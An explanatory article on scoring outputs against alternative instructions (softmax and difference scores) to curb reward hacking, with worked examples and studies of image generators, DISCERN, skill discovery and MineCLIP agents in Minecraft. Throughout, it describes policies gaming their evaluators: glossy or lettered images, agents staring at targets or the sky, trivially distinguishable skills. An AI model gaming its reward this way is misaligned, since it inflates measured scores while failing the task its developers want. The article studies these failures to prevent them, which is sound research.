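# Scoring outputs against alternative instructions as a guard against reward hacking

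## How an output is scored against other instructions

In reinforcement learning, a model called the policy produces an output in response to an instruction and receives a score as its reward. The training algorithm then makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The instruction may be a prompt for a picture, a question, a goal for a game character or a task for a robot arm, and the output may be an image, a text or a sequence of actions. Training needs far more scores than people can supply by hand, so a second model, called the evaluator or reward model, usually does the scoring.

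The evaluator's score is an imperfect proxy for what the developers want. Early in training, a higher score tends to mean a better output. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards outputs that the evaluator's own training data barely covered. There, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), superficial correlates of quality dominate the score. The result is reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while the outcome it stood for stays the same or gets worse.

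Reward hacking can occur without a long training run. In best-of-n sampling, a fixed model produces n outputs and a program keeps the one the evaluator scores highest. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, liken this to an auction, in which the winning bidder has typically overestimated the item's value. The larger n is, the more likely the evaluator is to have overrated the winning output. They prove that, for a broad class of such methods, true quality switches between rising and falling at most once as selection gets stronger. Where it rises and then falls, any selection beyond the peak is reward hacking.

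For example, a user might ask an image generator for a cartoon of two dogs and get a crisp photograph. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that training can cause a drift towards excessive photorealism, even for prompts that explicitly request a cartoon, and that some evaluators encourage garbled lettering nobody requested. According to *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), common image evaluators also overvalue bright lighting, high contrast, sharp detail and compositions centred on people. In its example, an image optimised against one such evaluator, HPSv3, scores highly and looks superficially polished but violates the details of its prompt.

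In all of these failures, the evaluator rewards something in the picture that would have scored just as well under almost any prompt. One possible remedy is to have the evaluator score the picture under its own prompt and under prompts it was not made for, then base the reward on how much higher it scores under its own.

### The absolute score and two contrastive ones

Here x is an instruction, y is an output, and r(x, y) is the evaluator's score of how well y fits x. Used by itself, r(x, y) is called the absolute score, and most training uses it.

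A contrastive score needs alternative instructions as well. Call the real instruction x₁ and the alternatives x₂ to x_K, so that there are K candidates in all. The softmax over instructions is

s(y) = exp(r(x₁, y)/τ) ÷ ( exp(r(x₁, y)/τ) + exp(r(x₂, y)/τ) + … + exp(r(x_K, y)/τ) )

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division turns the results into shares that add up to 1, so s(y) is the real instruction's share. The temperature τ sets how sharply the shares respond to differences in score. At a low temperature, the best-fitting instruction's share is close to 1, and at a very high temperature, each candidate's share is close to 1/K.

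The difference score is simpler. It takes one alternative and subtracts:

d(y) = r(x₁, y) − r(x₂, y)

With a single alternative, the softmax score s(y) equals 1/(1 + exp(−d(y)/τ)), which rises from 0 to 1 as the difference d(y) grows, so both scores rank any set of outputs in the same order. With several alternatives, the softmax behaves roughly like a difference between the scores of the real instruction and the best-fitting alternative, because the largest exponential dominates the sum. A far-fetched alternative adds almost nothing to the denominator.

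The two scores differ most at the extremes. The softmax can never exceed 1, and it flattens as it approaches that limit. It rises with r(x₁, y) at a rate of s(1 − s)/τ, which at temperature 1 is about 0.13 when s is 0.84 and about 0.01 when s is 0.99. A policy that already has a share of 0.99 therefore gains almost nothing by pushing the evaluator further. The difference score has no upper limit of its own and rises by the same amount with each further point of separation, so it keeps rewarding exaggeration. However, the flattening also means that the softmax hardly distinguishes an output that fits its instruction well from one that fits it superbly.

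### What the comparison cancels

Any evaluator's score can be split into four parts:

r(x, y) = m + a(x) + b(y) + c(x, y)

Here m is a constant, the average score over all the instructions and outputs under consideration. The instruction part a(x) accounts for some instructions getting higher scores than others whatever the output. The output-only part b(y) is the amount by which an image scores above or below average across instructions. The interaction c(x, y) is the remainder, which depends on the pairing of this output with this instruction.

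How much of a score comes from b(y) depends on what the evaluator is meant to measure. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates rewards for aesthetics and human preference from rewards for text-image alignment, such as an object detector that looks for what the prompt mentions. An aesthetic score depends on the output alone, almost by design, while an alignment score is meant to depend on the interaction between prompt and output but isn't guaranteed to.

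Put the four parts into the difference score and the constant and the output-only part drop out:

r(x₁, y) − r(x₂, y) = a(x₁) − a(x₂) + c(x₁, y) − c(x₂, y)

The instruction parts survive, but for a fixed pair of instructions they add the same amount to every output and cannot alter which output ranks higher. In the softmax the cancellation happens by division. Every exponential, above and below the line, contains the factor exp((m + b(y))/τ), and removing it leaves

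s(y) = exp((a(x₁) + c(x₁, y))/τ) ÷ the sum over k of exp((a(x_k) + c(x_k, y))/τ)

Adding any function of the output alone to the evaluator's score, whatever its size or form, leaves both contrastive scores unchanged. Using them therefore doesn't require knowing what the evaluator overvalues, or by how much.

This cancellation is useful because the output-only part is hard to measure. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) split the rewards of language models into a "prompt-free" and a "prompt-related" part. They don't measure the prompt-free part by averaging a response's score over prompts, because they think that average poorly reflects the evaluator's preference about the response alone. Instead, they take pairs of responses and use a binary search to find the number that, when subtracted from the gap between the two scores,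 makes the evaluator equally likely to prefer either response on average over prompts. They weight each prompt by how likely it was to have produced those two responses. The cancellation doesn't require this estimate, because it removes any term that depends only on y.

A contrastive reward cancels an unwanted preference only if that preference is additive. Suppose gloss doubled an image's scores instead of raising them all by the same amount. The differences between the scores would double too, so the glossy image would still gain. If the evaluator overvalued gloss only under prompts about animals, the preference would vary with the instruction and so be part of c(x, y). Comparing a prompt about dogs with a prompt about cars would then leave it in place. Experiments are needed to find out how far a given evaluator's faults are additive.

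### Two dogs, three dogs, two cats

In an example with invented scores, the real instruction is "two dogs", the alternatives are "three dogs" and "two cats", and the temperature is 1.

| Image | Score under "two dogs" | Under "three dogs" | Under "two cats" | Softmax | Difference from "three dogs" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain picture of two dogs | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.84 | 2 |
| Glossy picture, number of dogs unclear | 7 | 7 | 4 | 0.49 | 0 |
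| The written words "two dogs" | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 5 |

The glossy picture has the higher absolute score, 7 to the plain picture's 5. But it fits "three dogs" as well as it fits the real instruction, so the real instruction gets only about half of the total, and the difference score is zero. The plain picture scores higher on both contrastive measures.

In the four-part split, the glossy picture's 2-point lead over the plain one under "two dogs" comes entirely from the output-only part. The nine scores average 4. Across the three instructions, the glossy picture averages 6, so its output-only part is +2, and the plain picture averages 3.33, so its output-only part is −0.67. This gives the glossy picture a 2.67-point advantage that doesn't depend on the prompt. Without that advantage, it would trail the plain picture by 0.67 points under "two dogs".

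These results depended on having "three dogs" among the candidates. Without it, the plain picture scores 5 against 2 and the glossy one scores 7 against 4. Both then have a difference of 3 and a softmax of 0.95, so the comparison no longer separates them. "Three dogs" is a near alternative, one that differs from the real instruction in a single detail. Only an alternative with a different number of dogs can reveal that a picture is unclear about how many there are. Experiments with an image reward called TextNorm confirm that near alternatives matter.

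The image of the written words contains no dogs, but it scores higher than both pictures under either contrastive score. To an evaluator that responds to lettering, it fits "two dogs" and nothing else on the list. A contrastive score rewards anything that marks an output as belonging to its instruction, whether or not the output carries the instruction out. The written words came second under the absolute score, so the comparison has removed one way of cheating but made another more rewarding. Researchers have observed this exploit, written words in images, in practice.

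Even when nobody cheats, the cancellation has a drawback, because it also removes credit for general quality. Suppose a better artist redraws the plain picture with sounder anatomy and cleaner lines, and the evaluator rightly gives it three more points under every instruction. The scores become 8, 6 and 5, but the softmax is still 0.84. General quality and general bias both belong to the part of the score that depends only on the output, so comparing instructions cannot separate them.

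The same holds for any requirement that all the candidates share. If the three prompts had each begun with "a cartoon of", a photograph of two dogs would have lost little or nothing by being a photograph, because the missing style lowers the fit to all three prompts by about the same amount. A designer who wants good drawing or the right style must therefore either choose alternatives that differ on that point, such as "a photograph of two dogs", or add a separate quality score. A separate quality score is absolute, so it again allows the reward hacking that the comparison had prevented.

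### Comparing several outputs to one instruction

Much current training is already "relative", but in another sense. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, has the policy produce several outputs for one instruction and judges each by its standing within the group; the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as comparing multiple answers to a single question. The quantity that drives training is

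( r(x, yᵢ) − the group's average score ) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Every output in the group answers the same x, so subtracting the group's average score removes m and a(x). It leaves b(yᵢ) minus the group's average b, plus the corresponding interaction terms. A contrastive score does the opposite, removing b(yᵢ) but not a(x). Under "two dogs", the three images above have absolute scores of 5 for the plain picture, 7 for the glossy one and 6 for the written words. The average is 6, so the glossy picture ends up one point above it and the plain picture one point below, and training would push towards gloss.

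Preference comparisons between two outputs have the same property, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows formally. In the standard Bradley-Terry model of preferences, the probability that one output beats another depends only on the difference between their scores under the shared instruction. Two reward functions that differ by some function of the instruction alone therefore predict identical preferences. They also lead to the same best policy when training includes the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model. These results do not hold for rewards that differ by a function of the output.

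Most evaluators learn from pairs of outputs for the same prompt, one preferred and one not. Mao and colleagues point out that different examples in a dataset typically contain different pairs, so an evaluator can keep widening the gap between good and bad outputs, and keep lowering its training loss, while ignoring the prompts. This helps to explain why a large part of an evaluator's score can depend only on the output.

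Group-relative training has not always prevented reward hacking in practice. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained image generators this way and found that scores rose while the images became oversaturated under one evaluator (HPSv2) and unnaturally dark under another (UnifiedReward). They attribute this to dividing by the standard deviation. When an evaluator gives nearly the same score to every image in a group, the standard deviation is tiny, so dividing by it turns trivial gaps into strong training signals. They instead had a model compare the images in pairs and used each image's win rate as its reward, which they report substantially reduced the hacking.

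Win rates help by stopping the training algorithm from magnifying small biases in the evaluator, but they do not remove a consistent bias. A judge that favours the glossier of any two images will still give the glossy one a win rate near 1. Comparing outputs can also be combined with comparing instructions. A group-relative algorithm needs a number for each output, and that number can be a softmax over instructions instead of an absolute score. In the example, the group's scores would then be 0.84, 0.49 and 0.99, and training would push away from gloss but also towards lettering.

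### CLIP, an evaluator that learned by comparison

The evaluator in much of this work is CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text matches an image. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. One half of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers (an embedding), and the other half does the same for a text. The score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows.

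The model trained on batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. For each batch it computed the similarity of every image with every text, more than a billion combinations, of which only 32,768 were real pairs. For each image, a softmax over all the texts gave the correct text a share of the total, and the loss penalised a low share. For each text, a softmax over all the images did the same, and the final loss was the average of the two. The model also learned its temperature, which sets how much the similarities are multiplied before the exponential, with the multiplier capped at 100. At that cap, similarities of 0.30 and 0.28 give a ratio of more than seven to one, so small gaps between CLIP scores can matter a good deal.

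Half of CLIP's training, then, was a softmax over instructions, with captions in the place of instructions. It does not follow that the raw similarity is a contrastive score. Someone who rewards a policy with the cosine similarity to a single prompt has thrown the comparison away. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, derive what is left in the number. For an evaluator that has learned the softmax over captions perfectly,

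score = τ × log( p(caption given image) ÷ p(caption) ) + a term that depends on the image alone

The logarithm, called pointwise mutual information, measures how much likelier the caption is for this image than in general. The remaining term depends only on the output, here the image. Training rewarded choosing among captions for one image, and the term doesn't affect that choice because it is the same for every caption. But a policy chooses among images for one caption, so the term can change which image scores highest.

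CLIP is also trained to pick the right image for a given caption. This discourages an image-only term in its score, which would disturb the ranking of images. In a model that was perfect in both directions, that term could only be a constant. Real models are imperfect, so Lin and colleagues add an error term for limited capacity, training strategy and sampling, and some of that error may well depend on the image alone. CLIP also had limited training on the close comparisons a reward may depend on, because a random batch of captions seldom contains both "two dogs" and "three dogs" for otherwise similar scenes.

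### Mutual information and the contrastive bound

There is a theoretical reason to expect something from contrastive scores, and it comes from information theory. The mutual information between instructions X and outputs Y is

I(X; Y) = the average, over instructions and the outputs they produce, of log( p(x given y) ÷ p(x) )

Mutual information measures how much knowing the output reduces uncertainty about which instruction produced it. With four equally likely instructions, the initial uncertainty is 2 bits. If the output always reveals the instruction, the mutual information is 2 bits. If the policy returns the same glossy picture for every instruction, the mutual information is zero however high the picture scores, so a reward that tracked mutual information would also be zero.

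Computing mutual information directly is rarely possible for images or text, but the softmax offers a handle on it. The training loss in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) was a softmax of this type, built by comparing a true match with randomly sampled ones, and Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, gave the first proof that it yields a lower bound:

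I(X; Y) ≥ log K + the average of log s(y)

A share is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most zero and the right-hand side is at most log K. With the example's three candidates, the bound can certify at most 1.58 bits, even for a flawless policy. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the bound falls short even below that ceiling. When the true value is 2 bits, four candidates give at most 1.19 bits, although log K is 2, and sixty-four give at most 1.93. No finite number of candidates closes the gap. The softmax is therefore a poor estimate of the mutual information, but a policy that raises it still raises a guaranteed minimum.

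Poole and colleagues also show that the bound is highest when the evaluator equals log p(y given x) plus any function of y. That function can be anything because, as before, terms that depend only on the output cancel in the softmax over instructions. Training an evaluator only on that softmax therefore doesn't determine the output-only part of its score.

Mutual information between instructions and outputs can be high even when the policy doesn't follow the instructions. If a policy put a red border on every picture for "two dogs" and a blue border on every picture for "three dogs", the instruction could be recovered perfectly from the border alone. With a fixed evaluator, this code is rewarded only if the evaluator happens to respond to borders in that way. An evaluator that keeps training alongside the policy can learn the code, and the bound on mutual information will rise as both converge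 on it.

The proof also requires the alternatives to be independent draws from the same distribution as the real instructions, a condition that practical rewards often break. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019) shows that when the draws are not independent, the quantity is neither a lower nor an upper bound on mutual information. A near alternative such as "three dogs", written specially to go with "two dogs", is far from an independent draw. It may well make a better reward, as it did in the example, but the bound is no longer guaranteed.

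## DISCERN: an agent rewarded when its goal can be guessed

DISCERN, a system DeepMind researchers built in 2018, applied the comparison of instructions to agents in video games and simulated robots. Each instruction is a picture of a situation, such as a game screen with a submarine in the top left corner. The agent has a fixed number of steps to reach that situation, and its output is the final screen. A second network, the evaluator, then tries to identify the goal from a small set of pictures using only that screen. *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a cooperative game in which the agent communicates its goal by acting. The agent receives no game score or human demonstrations.

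### How the agent and the evaluator train together

The goals are screens the agent has already seen, taken from a buffer of 1,024 in which new screens occasionally replace old ones. As the agent gets better at moving around, it adds screens it could not have reached before, so the goals become harder without anyone designing a curriculum. One version of the buffer favours screens that differ from the rest.

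For each attempt, the program draws a goal g at random from the buffer. The agent acts for 50 steps in the games, or 100 in the robot tasks, and gets a reward only after the last step. The evaluator turns the final screen s and the goal g into embeddings scaled to length 1, using image features from the agent's own network and one small extra layer. It measures the fit between the two screens by the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

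To train the evaluator, the program also draws K decoys from the same buffer and computes share(g), the goal's share in a softmax over the goal and the decoys. Each score in the softmax is a cosine multiplied by an inverse temperature β = 1/τ, which is set to K + 1. The experiments used four decoys, so β was 5. Because a cosine cannot exceed 1, a perfect match against four decoys with cosines of 0 would get a share of only 0.40 if β were 1. With β at 5, it gets 0.97. Training adjusts the embedding to raise the logarithm of the share, which pulls the final screen towards its goal and away from the decoys.

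Early on, the agent rarely reaches its goal, so it has few successes to learn from. In a quarter of the attempts, the program therefore replaces the goal afterwards with one of the last three frames the agent reached and sets the reward to 1. This is called goal relabelling or hindsight experience replay. The evaluator also trains on the relabelled attempts, which encourages similar embeddings for screens that are close together in time.

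The agent and the evaluator learn at the same time, so the reward comes to track what the agent can control. In the game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine among fish. The game determines where the fish end up, so their final positions give no information about the agent's goal. The submarine's position becomes informative as soon as the agent steers even slightly towards its goals. The evaluator can raise the goal's share only by relying on the submarine. The agent then gets more reward for steering well, which makes the submarine's position a better clue. A reward based on pixel similarity would instead penalise the agent for every misplaced fish.

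### Tests in games and simulated robots

Warde-Farley and colleagues compared DISCERN with three other rewards. One measured pixel distance from the goal. Another used an embedding from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress image features and reconstruct them. The third came from an adversarial network trained to distinguish a pair of identical goal images from a pair containing the final screen and the goal. All the agents used the same policy architecture and relabelling, so the tests isolated the effect of how the evaluator had learned.

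In the Atari games Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge, an attempt succeeded if the player's character ended within 10% of the playable area of its goal position, both horizontally and vertically. DISCERN reached a large fraction of the goals, and none of the three alternatives reached them reliably. Relabelling was essential, since without it DISCERN reached only 11.4% of goals on Seaquest and 8% on Montezuma's Revenge. An agent that learned only from relabelled attempts, with no learned reward, reached 12% and 11.4%, about as many as random play.

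Results were more mixed on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks. Each agent faced 100 fixed goals with 20 trials per goal, and DISCERN did best on several tasks but not all. On cartpole, where a moving cart has to balance a pole, it matched the cart's position but ignored the pole's angle. The autoencoder agent matched both when the pole hung down but neither when it pointed up. No method had meaningful success on a task with a robot arm. In DeepMind Lab, a first-person 3D world, DISCERN learned to match roughly where the wall and the horizon appeared in the goal image, but not the place and viewpoint from which the image was taken.

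The cartpole result may be a mild case of the problem in the coloured-border example, where a policy can make its instruction identifiable without carrying it out. Four randomly drawn decoys will seldom show the cart in the same place as the goal does, so the cart's position is usually enough to pick out the goal. The pole, which is much harder to control, then adds little useful information for the evaluator. Near alternatives, meaning decoys with the same cart position but a different pole angle, would have made the pole matter.

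### Comparison in training and comparison in the reward

A system like this can use comparison in the evaluator's training, where decoys teach it which features identify a goal. It can also use comparison in the reward, by paying the agent according to the goal's share. DISCERN does only the first. Its mathematical objective calls for a reward of log share(g), but Warde-Farley and colleagues instead paid

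reward = max(0, cos(s, g))

which is an absolute score. They found it better behaved, because it lies between 0 and 1, and less noisy, because it doesn't depend on which decoys the program happened to draw. They give no measurements of the difference.

As an example of this noise, suppose the final screen has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the goal. If all four decoys have a cosine of 0, the goal's share is 0.96 and its logarithm is −0.04. If one decoy is nearly a copy of the goal and also has a cosine of 0.9, the share drops to 0.49 and the logarithm to −0.71, although the agent did equally well. The absolute reward is 0.9 in both cases. Later CLIP rewards for game agents avoided this noise by using the same alternatives every time.

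However, the absolute reward loses the cancellation that the softmax provides. Suppose two goals have embeddings 60 degrees apart and the agent finds a screen whose embedding lies halfway between them. The screen's cosine with either goal is 0.87, so an agent that always ended there would get 87% of the maximum reward while ignoring its instructions. Under the softmax, with the other goal as the only decoy, that agent would get 0.5, no better than chance, while an agent that reached its goal would get 0.92.

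DISCERN has some protection against this because its evaluator keeps learning from the agent's latest behaviour. Relabelling would at times make the halfway screen the goal, with the two original goals among the decoys. Training would then push the embeddings of the original goals away from that of the halfway screen, and the reward for ending there would fall. This correction would not happen if the evaluator had stopped learning. In the published tests, all the agents received absolute rewards, and only the source of the reward differed. The results therefore support using comparison in the evaluator's training, but they do not show whether using it in the reward would have made the reward harder to exploit.

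### Skills that differ without being useful

The methods that DISCERN grew out of do use comparison in the reward. In *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016), the agent receives a code for an "option", a way of behaving that has no meaning at first. A network tries to infer the option from the state in which the agent stops, and the reward is

log q(option given final state) − log p(option)

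where q is the network's estimate and p is the probability of drawing that option in the first place. With 30 equally likely options, the reward is 0 when the network is reduced to chance and about 3.4 when it is certain and right. In a grid world that pushed the agent in a random direction a fifth of the time, the 30 options came to lead to different, well-defined places.

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, extended the idea to simulated bodies. Their method, DIAYN, infers the skill from every state along the way, not just the last, and draws all skills equally often. They found that when the earlier method learned how often to use each option, it soon settled on a handful and stopped training the rest. DIAYN's skills for a two-legged "half cheetah" included running forwards, running backwards and doing flips. In several benchmark environments, one of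 the skills solved the standard task although the agent had never received the reward for it.

But nothing in the reward requires skills to be useful. *CIC* (2022) gives the extreme example of an agent with four skills on a grid of 100 squares. If each skill moves the agent to a different neighbouring square, an observer can always tell which skill it used. The mutual information is then 2 bits, the maximum for four skills, even though the agent has visited only four squares. The evaluator is not mistaken here, since the skills really are distinguishable. *Explore, Discover and Learn* (2020) argues that the reward can even discourage exploration, because the agent is rewarded for reaching familiar states where the skills are already easy to tell apart, and gets nothing for reaching new ones.

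In *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2022), Park, Choi and colleagues found the same thing on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. When they gave DIAYN skills that varied continuously instead of a fixed list, it learned to hold different poses on the spot. A pose is enough to identify a skill, and it is much easier to learn than walking. Eysenbach and colleagues had reported jumping and walking on Ant with a fixed list, so the outcome evidently depends on the set-up. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (2026) still lists redundant and locally confined skills as a known result of these methods when the state has many dimensions.

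### The remedies

Eysenbach and colleagues anticipated this problem, writing that a slight difference in states can make two skills distinguishable without making them meaningfully diverse. They therefore rewarded each skill for acting as randomly as possible while remaining recognisable. A skill that moves randomly has to stay well away from the others, or it will stray into states where the evaluator can't distinguish them. The poses on Ant suggest that this incentive can be too weak. Another common fix is to give the evaluator only the robot's horizontal position, so that posing earns no reward. This works, but someone must choose the relevant features in advance, and the agent then neglects skills that don't involve travelling.

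Park and colleagues changed the reward instead. Their method, LSD, learns a map φ from states to a space of skills, where each skill z is a direction, and pays

( φ(next state) − φ(current state) ) · z

on the condition that φ never places two states further apart than they really are. A large reward therefore requires a large change in the state. On Ant, LSD learned to travel far in almost every direction without being told which features mattered.

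This reward is absolute, and Park and colleagues identified a way to exploit it when the skills form a list. The usual code for skill number k is a row of zeros with a 1 in position k. These codes do not average to zero, so an agent could go to the same distant place under every skill and still collect a good reward on average. They replaced the zeros with −1/(N − 1), where N is the number of skills, which turns the reward into

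the change in the k-th element of φ − the average change in its other elements

This is a difference score against all the other skills at once, so a policy that ignores its skill now gets zero reward on average. Unlike a softmax, the score also keeps rising as the agent goes further. The resulting sixteen skills on Ant were five ways of moving about, six rotations, three poses and two flips.

Park and colleagues note that distance may mean little when the state is an image, and *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) argues that maximising distance travelled can also produce simple or trivial behaviour. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) describes later methods that measure distance by how hard a change is to bring about, the time needed to get from one state to another, or differences in language descriptions.

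Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, argue that the success of one such method, METRA, doesn't require abandoning mutual information. They show that METRA trains its evaluator in nearly the same way as a contrastive loss would, while its reward contains only the similarity to the agent's own skill. Their simpler method, CSF, makes the same split openly and performs about as well as METRA on most of six simulated tasks. It is the same division that DISCERN had made, and they tested what happens without it. The full contrastive reward would be

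Δφ · z − log( the average of exp(Δφ · z′) over all skills z′ )

where Δφ is the change in φ over one step. The skills are spread evenly over all directions, so the second term depends only on the size of that change and grows with it. When Zheng and colleagues included this term in the reward on Ant, CSF failed to discover skills. The flattening that limits how much a policy can gain by exaggerating also reduces the incentive to move further, and for exploration that incentive was essential.

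For agents that pursue goals, the variety of instructions also matters. DISCERN's training does not directly reward variety among its goals, and an agent that stays near its starting point will fill its goal buffer with similar screens. *Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2019) therefore gives extra weight to rarely visited states when choosing goals. The paper compares this method with DISCERN and others on three simulated robot-arm tasks, opening a door, pushing a puck and lifting a ball, all from camera images. Skew-Fit ended closest to the goals. The earlier methods most often failed because their goals collapsed to a narrow set, so the agent practised reaching only a fraction of the possible states. On a real robot, Skew-Fit learned to open a door with a 95% success rate and no human-designed reward.

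Other researchers now rely on something other than the comparison to make skills useful. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) has agents compete in games, which gives them a reason to learn moves such as punching. It uses mutual information only to sort the moves into a small set of distinct skills that a human player can select.

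## CLIP rewards for agents in Minecraft, a simulated home and a phone

DISCERN's evaluator kept learning alongside the agent, but in 2022 and 2023 three groups of researchers built rewards on evaluators that stay fixed while the agent learns. The instructions were sentences, such as "shear a sheep", instead of pictures. The evaluator was CLIP or a model derived from it, and it scored how well the agent's view matched the sentence. A fixed evaluator's errors persist throughout training, so the agent has millions of steps in which to find them.

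All three groups used alternative instructions in the reward itself, whereas DISCERN had used them only to train the evaluator. To test whether this makes a reward harder to exploit, one would train two agents that differ only in their reward, one using the contrastive score and the other plain CLIP similarity, and compare what they actually achieve. Only one group made this comparison, and it covered just a few tasks.

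### MineCLIP: the share above chance

Minecraft is a game with no fixed goal, in which players gather materials, build, and hunt or fight creatures in a world made of blocks. In *MINEDOJO*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) wanted agents to follow written instructions in the game without anyone designing a reward for each one. They trained MineCLIP, a version of CLIP for short videos, on 640,000 pairs of YouTube clips and transcripts. It measures how similar the embedding of the last 16 frames the agent has seen is to the embedding of an instruction.

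At every step, the program computes a softmax over the real task description and a set of alternatives. The real description's share is P, the total number of descriptions is N, and the reward is

reward = max(P − 1/N, 0)

Random guessing would give a share of 1/N, so the agent is rewarded only for the amount above that. With four descriptions, chance is 0.25, so a share of 0.85 gives a reward of 0.60 and a share of 0.20 gives none. For "shear a sheep", the alternatives include "milk a cow", "hunt a cow" and "hunt a sheep", which is a near alternative because only the action differs.

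Compared with using P alone as the reward, subtracting the chance level raised the agent's success rate from 8.6% to 64.5% for milking a cow and from zero to 83.5% for hunting one. Fan and colleagues explain the subtraction as a way to ignore values of P too uncertain to be meaningful. It may also have helped by removing an incentive to prolong attempts. An agent rewarded with P receives about 1/N per step even when nothing relevant is in view, and killing an animal ends the attempt, so success would stop that reward.

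On eight tasks that the game can check automatically, the researchers compared MineCLIP with a hand-written reward and a reward for final success alone. The hand-written rewards used information hidden from MineCLIP, such as the distance to the animal or whether a blow had landed. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs, for the version of MineCLIP that accounts for frame order.

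| Task | MineCLIP reward | Hand-written reward | Success reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 | 62.8 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 | 48.3 | 0.3 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 | 52.3 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 | 41.9 | 0.3 |
| Fight a spider | 80.5 | 87.5 | 47.8 |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3 | 49.8 | 8.8 |
| Fight a zombie pigman | 1.6 | 13.6 | 0.0 |
| Fight an enderman | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The averages are about 37% for MineCLIP, 45% for the hand-written rewards and 7% for the success reward. Fan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the first two (p = 0.40) and called MineCLIP competitive. But a test on eight tasks could easily miss a real difference, especially when results vary so much between runs (milking scored 64.5 ± 37.1). MineCLIP clearly helped, but it may still be worse than a good hand-written reward.

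On these eight tasks, the MineCLIP agents also received a reward for actual success, which the game verified. MineCLIP only had to guide them towards that goal, which limits how much an agent could gain from a high MineCLIP score without succeeding.

Fan and colleagues also tried OpenAI's original CLIP in place of MineCLIP. Those agents failed every attempt at all eight tasks, including fighting spiders, where agents trained with only the success reward had succeeded 47.8% of the time. The researchers suspect that CLIP's scores misled the agents because Minecraft's creatures look so unlike real animals. Every version of the MineCLIP reward used the softmax over descriptions, so none of the tests compared a contrastive score with an absolute one, and we cannot tell from the results how much the alternative descriptions contributed.

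### Staring at the target

Four further tasks had no automatic check, so MineCLIP supplied the entire reward. They were finding a nether portal (a gateway to another part of the game), finding an ocean, digging a hole and laying carpet. Here Fan and colleagues report that an agent rewarded with MineCLIP's share could learn to stare at the object without going up to it. For these tasks they switched to rewarding the change in the share:

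reward = P now − P one step earlier

These changes sum to the final share minus the first over an attempt, so an agent that only stares earns nothing after its first good view. However, the change-based reward did poorly with moving animals. Success at milking fell to 7.6%, and no attempt at either hunting task succeeded.

Comparing instructions does not remove the reward for staring at a distant portal, because that view fits "find a nether portal" better than it fits the other tasks. The high share therefore comes from the interaction between view and instruction. The view is enough to identify the task before the agent has completed it, as the cart's position was in DISCERN's cartpole test. Adding an alternative such as "a nether portal in the distance" might have helped, if MineCLIP could distinguish the two.

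MineCLIP also classified attempts at these four tasks as successes or failures. People selected 100 successful and 100 failed attempts per task to check its accuracy, and its classifications matched theirs almost perfectly. It classified 91.6% of the agents' attempts to dig a hole and 97.6% of their attempts to lay carpet as successful. But MineCLIP had also provided the reward, so if an agent had learned to exploit its errors, it would have classified those attempts as successful too. High accuracy on the selected attempts does not rule this out, because training can lead an agent to views unlike any in that set.

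In *Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Lu, 2024), an agent trained on the MineCLIP reward and told to dig a hole dug out one block, then stood beside the shallow hole and looked at it. Jiang and Lu consider this a reasonable reading of the instruction, which gives no depth, but an agent trained on their own reward climbed into the hole and kept digging. In hunting tasks, their MineCLIP agents tended to stare at the animal from afar and succeeded in 0% to 5% of attempts. Jiang and Lu describe the MineCLIP reward only as the similarity between frames and instruction, so the staring may have occurred under an absolute score.

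Their own reward, which uses comparison only to locate the animal, raised success at hunting to between 30% and 71%. For each small patch of the image, the program computes a softmax over the target's name and about 70 other common Minecraft nouns, and keeps the patches where the target's name clearly scores highest. The reward increases with the area those patches cover, with extra weight on the centre of the view. Approaching the animal therefore keeps raising the reward long after its identity is clear.

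*Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (Jiang, Yue and colleagues, 2023) reports a clearer case of reward hacking under a contrastive score. The experiment used the full MineCLIP formula, which includes comparing against alternative prompts and subtracting the score expected by chance. The agent trained with the official MineCLIP to hunt a chicken tended to keep looking at the sky. It never succeeded in any of four training runs, even though a kill would have earned it a large extra reward from the game.

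Presumably the sky scored higher under "hunt a chicken" than under the alternative instructions, and the softmax cannot cancel that error. Jiang and colleagues blame MineCLIP's training data, in which the transcript often doesn't match what is on screen.

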